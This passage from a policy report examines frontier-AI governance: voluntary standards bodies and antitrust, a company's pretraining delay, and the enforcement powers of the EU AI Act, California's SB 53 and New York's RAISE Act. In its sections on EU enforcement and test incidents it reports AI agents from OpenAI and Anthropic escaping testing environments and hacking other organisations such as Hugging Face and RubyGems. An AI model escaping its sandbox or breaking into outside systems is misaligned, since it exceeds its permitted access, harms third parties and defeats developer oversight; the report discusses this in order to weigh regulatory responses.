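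### Who should write the rules and who should pay

The Council on Foreign Relations has a proposal for avoiding this, written by three people, including former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would separate the people who define "safe" from those who build the testing tools and those who carry out the tests, and give each group its own budget. AI companies would not fund the writing of the definitions, but they would pay, perhaps through MLCommons, for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use.

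The plan follows the difference in incentives fairly closely. A company that pays for a secure test laboratory has little control over the results, but one that pays the people who set the pass mark may get an easier one. The plan needs neutral funding, though, and the federal testing centre's small budget suggests that the government may not provide much.

The same paper calls for guaranteed access to models, rather than access granted one release at a time. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. Without strong security, a safety body could make dangerous models easier to steal.

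Even with independent funding and access, the standards body would still have to decide which risks to measure. Companies and security agencies worry most about hacking and weapons, while many people worry about jobs, privacy and inequality. The Council's paper expresses doubt that the public would trust a body that ignored those concerns, or that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would readily accept standards from a body funded by American companies.

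Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions for everyone without political accountability. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. The poll undermines any claim that voluntary standards reflect what the public asked for, though it cannot show that regulation would work. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised the idea that AI companies can police themselves.

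Small developers have a different complaint, which is that certification would take a larger share of their revenue. If certification cost $5 million a model, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it to certify one model, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can happen even if everyone who wrote the standard cares about safety. The authority could reduce the burden by applying its strictest rules only to the most capable models and by helping small developers pay for tests.

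If a standard required companies to monitor their users and withdraw faulty models, open-weight developers might be unable to comply however much they spent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from such a rule because they all sell access to closed models. The rule might also be a good one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An authority that wanted both open-weight and closed-model developers to trust its standard would need open-weight developers and independent scientists on the committee that wrote it.

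### Would it delay a law?

Opponents of regulation can point to the Joint Commitment when asked what they would do instead. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race can reduce the risks.

Private standards can also make a law easier to write, as Gadinis believes happened in Europe. Congress would not have to invent an auditing system if a working one already existed. The Commitment's effect on legislation depends partly on how the companies use their influence. It could speed up a law if they ask Congress to make the four layers compulsory, but will probably slow one down if they present it as evidence that legislation is unnecessary. Héritier and Eckert's European cases suggest that the companies would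 also have less reason to keep their promises once the threat of a law was gone.

### What antitrust law allows

A standards body brings competitors together, which can itself be a legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

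Developing tests together carries fairly little antitrust risk. Under a 1984 law, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research, and companies that notify the government of a project in advance normally face only single rather than triple damages. In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies taking part in them. To qualify, an organisation must be open to affected parties, balance their interests and offer a way to appeal. An authority controlled by only three companies might therefore fail to qualify, which gives the founders a practical reason to admit their rivals.

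The Supreme Court has also ruled against a company that manipulated a safety standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of its model code. The rival sued, and in 1988 the Court held that the steel company in the case was not immune from antitrust law. An open-weight developer could bring a similar claim if closed developers wrote a rule mainly to exclude it.

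The antitrust risk of sharing information depends on what the companies share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that exchanging technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing prices and launch dates is much riskier. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers information about worrying new capabilities. This is harder to classify because a warning that a model has learned to find software flaws may also reveal what a competitor will soon sell.

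An agreement to slow down carries the greatest antitrust risk. If companies all promised not to train or release a model for six months, they would be limiting what customers could buy. They could argue that the pause made the products safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that an industry cannot defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because that decision belongs to Congress.

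The car industry's history is one reason for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Outsiders can struggle to tell whether companies have agreed to be careful or to avoid costly improvements.

To reduce their antitrust risk, AI companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, although a favourable answer does not stop a private lawsuit. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act that give participants a defence against antitrust claims, but only if the government follows a formal procedure. Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment does not provide that defence by itself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse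 price-fixing by showing that federal officials had knowingly gone along with it.

Federal oversight would also have helped protect the Standards Authority from antitrust claims. Courts have sometimes found that securities law overrides antitrust law where the SEC supervises a private body. A private AI authority without a supervising agency could not rely on those rulings, and its legal position would be weakest if it tried to coordinate the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind.

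### What one company's delay achieves

A company that slows down on its own does not have this problem. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

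This is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, and it goes beyond what the Joint Commitment requires. But the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks.

Most of one company's delay can be lost if a rival is close behind. Suppose Anthropic would develop a dangerous capability on day 300 and its nearest rival would do so on day 303. If Anthropic alone waits 42 days, the rival gets there first and the capability arrives only three days later than it would have. It would arrive 42 days later if every developer waited. These dates are invented, and Anthropic's delay is not a full stop, because its smaller-scale research continues.

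The estimate measures only when the capability arrives, not what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model, and better filters could stop people from misusing it. Both would help even if a rival released a similar model first, though less if that rival had weaker safeguards. The announcement might also persuade other companies to wait. Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down.

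Companies that respond to one another's public decisions without making an agreement face fairly low legal risk. An explicit offer to pause if rivals do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. If Congress ordered the same pause for every developer, complying would not be collusion.

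## What law can do that voluntary bodies cannot

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Both companies later gave documents voluntarily to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A company that ignores such requests risks a fine. The proposed findings exchange could have asked the same questions, but a company could have declined to answer.

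The office has had this power only since 2 August 2026, although the duties it enforces had applied for a year by then.

### Six powers and their substitutes

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

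The table compares the powers behind these duties with those in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Power | European Union | California and New York | Nearest voluntary substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach companies that decline to join | Covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market | Cover developers of the largest models | Customers who insist on a certificate |
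| Compel information | Article 91 | Duties to publish frameworks and report incidents | Questionnaires and the proposed findings exchange |
| Inspect a model | Article 92 | None | Access that a developer grants to an evaluator |
| Block or withdraw a model | Article 93 | None | A developer's own promise to pause, or removal by a hosting platform |
| Fine | Article 101, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Expulsion or loss of a label |
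| Compensate victims | Product Liability Directive, for individuals | No new right for victims to sue | Licence terms that a court might enforce |

The EU's AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, according to the European Commission. A developer that leaves a voluntary body may lose only a label, but it would have to give up its European customers to escape the Act. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, but it must still obey the Act. Companies that don't sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

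Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give a reason and a deadline, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer. The researchers who scored the White House commitments had to rely on what companies published, but the AI Office can also ask for unpublished information. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file formal complaints with the Commission, which may give the AI Office further leads.

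If the documents are not enough, or the office suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. It can demand access to the source code and appoint independent experts to run the tests. These experts could write a critical report without risking their access, unlike evaluators who depend on a company's invitation.

*Article 93* gives the Commission the power to "request" that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Refusal can lead to a fine. If a provider offers its own plan to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that plan legally binding. But developers do not need permission to release a model, so the Commission would often act only after it was in use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider could claim to have fixed the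 problem, or shut down one model and use another.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for one with €50 million it would be 30% of a year's sales. Suppose the larger company could gain €100 million by skipping a month of tests. Even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was at least one in six. The Commission must hear the company's side before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

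Fines go to public funds, so victims need a separate claim to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person claiming for an injury or certain other losses has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product involuntarily. If an agent escaped, courts would have to decide whether that excuse was enough or whether to examine what the developer had done to prevent the escape.

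A voluntary coalition could set up a compensation fund, but companies would choose whether to pay into it, and those most likely to cause harm would have the least reason to tell the coalition about their risks.

### What California and New York require

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

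Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on mostly the same companies. However, it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

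In one respect, the voluntary findings exchange would cover more than California's SB 53. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison with the EU Act that found SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to combine several small, related incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If an agent breaks into another company without hurting anyone, the incident may therefore fall outside the definition, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The exchange's draft rules clearly cover such a break-in, but no one has to follow them.

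### Open weights

The White House framework exempts open models, but the EU exempts them only in part, and California does not. The EU's AI Act excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork, although they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, its provider loses that exemption and has the same duties as a closed developer. California's SB 53 applies to open and closed developers alike, based on how much computing they used and how much revenue they have.

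Both laws can make a developer test a model before publishing its weights. They can do much less after publication, because even a Commission order to withdraw the model would not delete existing copies.

The Act also does little about people who modify those copies. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, someone who changes a model becomes its provider under the Commission's rules only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ further operations. The fine-tuning that Maiwald and colleagues used to undo a safeguard would fall far below any such threshold. Someone who removes a model's safeguards at home could still break criminal law by using it to hurt people, but would not have the legal duties of an AI developer.

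### Tests that go wrong

European officials may struggle to use their new powers in the cases that prompted the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm. OpenAI can argue that this exclusion covers the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached another company's servers, although lawmakers were probably thinking of planned trials. The Commission also told Soares that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pretraining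 run until its retirement.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Pistillo, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, suggests a way to reconcile these rules. He argues that the Act probably does not cover early research and testing, but does cover a model once a company puts it to work internally, unless the company built and uses it only for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that writes a company's code but might not cover a prototype in a hacking test, though he calls the question open. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

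On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission or a court rejects that argument, voluntary scrutiny such as METR's investigation will remain the main outside check on this kind of accident in Europe.

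A legal duty also does not guarantee a report. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required. The Commission could not impose fines at the time, so its response to later cases will be a better test of the law.

### How a promise became a statute

SB 53's main requirement, a published safety framework, began as a voluntary practice. It became law in about two years:

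1. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents over the next eight months, and each company decided what its own should contain.
2. In May 2024 companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish frameworks, and most of those that had made the promise kept it by March 2025.
3. In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, but the developers of the most advanced models that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, give it to the AI Office and go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.
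4. In September 2025 California made publication compulsory for large developers. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.
5. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.
6. In June 2026 members of the House of Representatives proposed a similar duty for the whole country.

Some of the frameworks' contents also became part of official rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all set thresholds for models that could automate AI research, and Pistillo notes that the Code of Practice lists the same ability as a source of systemic risk. Legislators had a dozen frameworks to read, so they knew that companies could write them.

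The requirements that became law in California's SB 53 were ones that companies already accepted. In 2024 the legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has none of these requirements and leaves each developer to set its own thresholds. Voluntary frameworks made it easier to pass a law, but they may also have made a weaker law seem sufficient.

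SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore respond to the threat of penalties by promising less, or by keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the law did not stop it from weakening the policy in February 2026.

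Signing the EU's Code is a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But Schwab and colleagues point out that only an official European standard would give companies a legal presumption that they comply, and no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that did not sign. The underlying duties apply to all companies, but for now the most detailed rules apply only to those that signed.

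### Where law falls short

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act still fits agents badly, because it assumes that an AI system stays much the same after a company deploys it and that a person stands between the system and its effects. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as those in education and the courts, to December 2027 or August 2028. By contrast, Nvidia's alliance proposed its findings exchange within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

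Regulators are also short of staff. The unit that uses the new European powers had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to a report that Soares cites, its first information requests went to more than 30 providers, or about one for each member of staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the office has the powers it needs but wants it to have more resources, expertise and political support. Article 92 allows outside evaluators to do some of the testing, but a regulator needs enough skilled staff of its own to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

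The European Commission calls informal "compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This saves staff time and may fix problems faster than a court case. It also makes everyday supervision resemble a voluntary scheme, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether officials are solving problems quietly or avoiding conflict. The difference is that the office can change its approach if a company stops cooperating, as it did in October.

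The Act also relies heavily on rules written outside government. Private standards bodies write European standards, and the companies with the most to gain or lose can afford to send the most experts. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement, together with the discretion the Act gives providers, could dilute the limits on AI agents. The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same danger. Under the Act, though, the Commission can still reject a company's account of how it complies.

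Law is harder to apply across borders. European law can reach a Chinese developer that wants European customers, but not one that has no European customers and whose model spreads through copies. A developer may also do only what each market requires. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra documents, so EU law might not improve safety elsewhere. The opposing view is that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. This view seems stronger for measures such as filtering training data, and weaker for reports and summaries.

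### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Most governments have not given their officials anything like the EU's powers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. They read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision that dealt with general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses, and reporting incidents. Only 22% of these provisions were in binding law.

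They found 136 provisions on testing, of which 90 provided for self-assessment. Thirty allowed an independent tester, including some that offered a choice between the two. Only six of the 136 were legally binding, and two of those, in the EU and South Korea, put a duty on the company that built the model. Most of the others named a kind of test without stating what counted as passing it. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which matter greatly for biological weapons, appeared only twice.

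Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office could act on what it found. Britain's AISI has more technical experience than most of the others, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies agree to share. In this respect, a government institute can be more like METR than like a regulator.

The figures describe what the documents require, not what officials and companies do. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a non-binding rule there may be stronger than it looks. The counts also give a brief clause the same weight as a detailed one, and the researchers chose the jurisdictions rather than sampling at random. Even so, a country can have an AI strategy, a safety institute and a long list of recommended tests and still leave developers to judge their own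 models.

### The fight over state laws

With Congress deadlocked, state laws are the main legal check on frontier developers in the United States. Several federal proposals would override those laws, and their details help show whether voluntary practice leads to law or replaces it.

The most developed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risks, the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models. Like SB 53, it uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to define a catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be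 "federalized", in the words of a document from Trahan's office, though state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

This supports the view that laws can build on voluntary practice. The draft would make a type of document that one company invented in 2023 mandatory nationwide, with penalties that could be heavier than California's. It would also help voluntary bodies directly by extending a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

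The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, whether or not the federal rules had kept up. Americans for Responsible Innovation president Brad Carson said it would turn the current minimum into "a federal ceiling". For example, California could now amend SB 53's definition of an incident to cover agents that escape and hack other companies without injuring anyone. Under the draft, the state might have to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to run out. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, but many of the failures that worry safety researchers happen during development.

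The threat of state legislation gives companies a reason to keep their voluntary promises, so an override that removed that threat would also weaken those promises. The effect of an override depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A national duty to publish frameworks, with a regulator able to inspect models, could achieve more than three separate state laws. If Congress put little in their place, companies would be left mostly to regulate themselves.

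Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would go further than the House draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.
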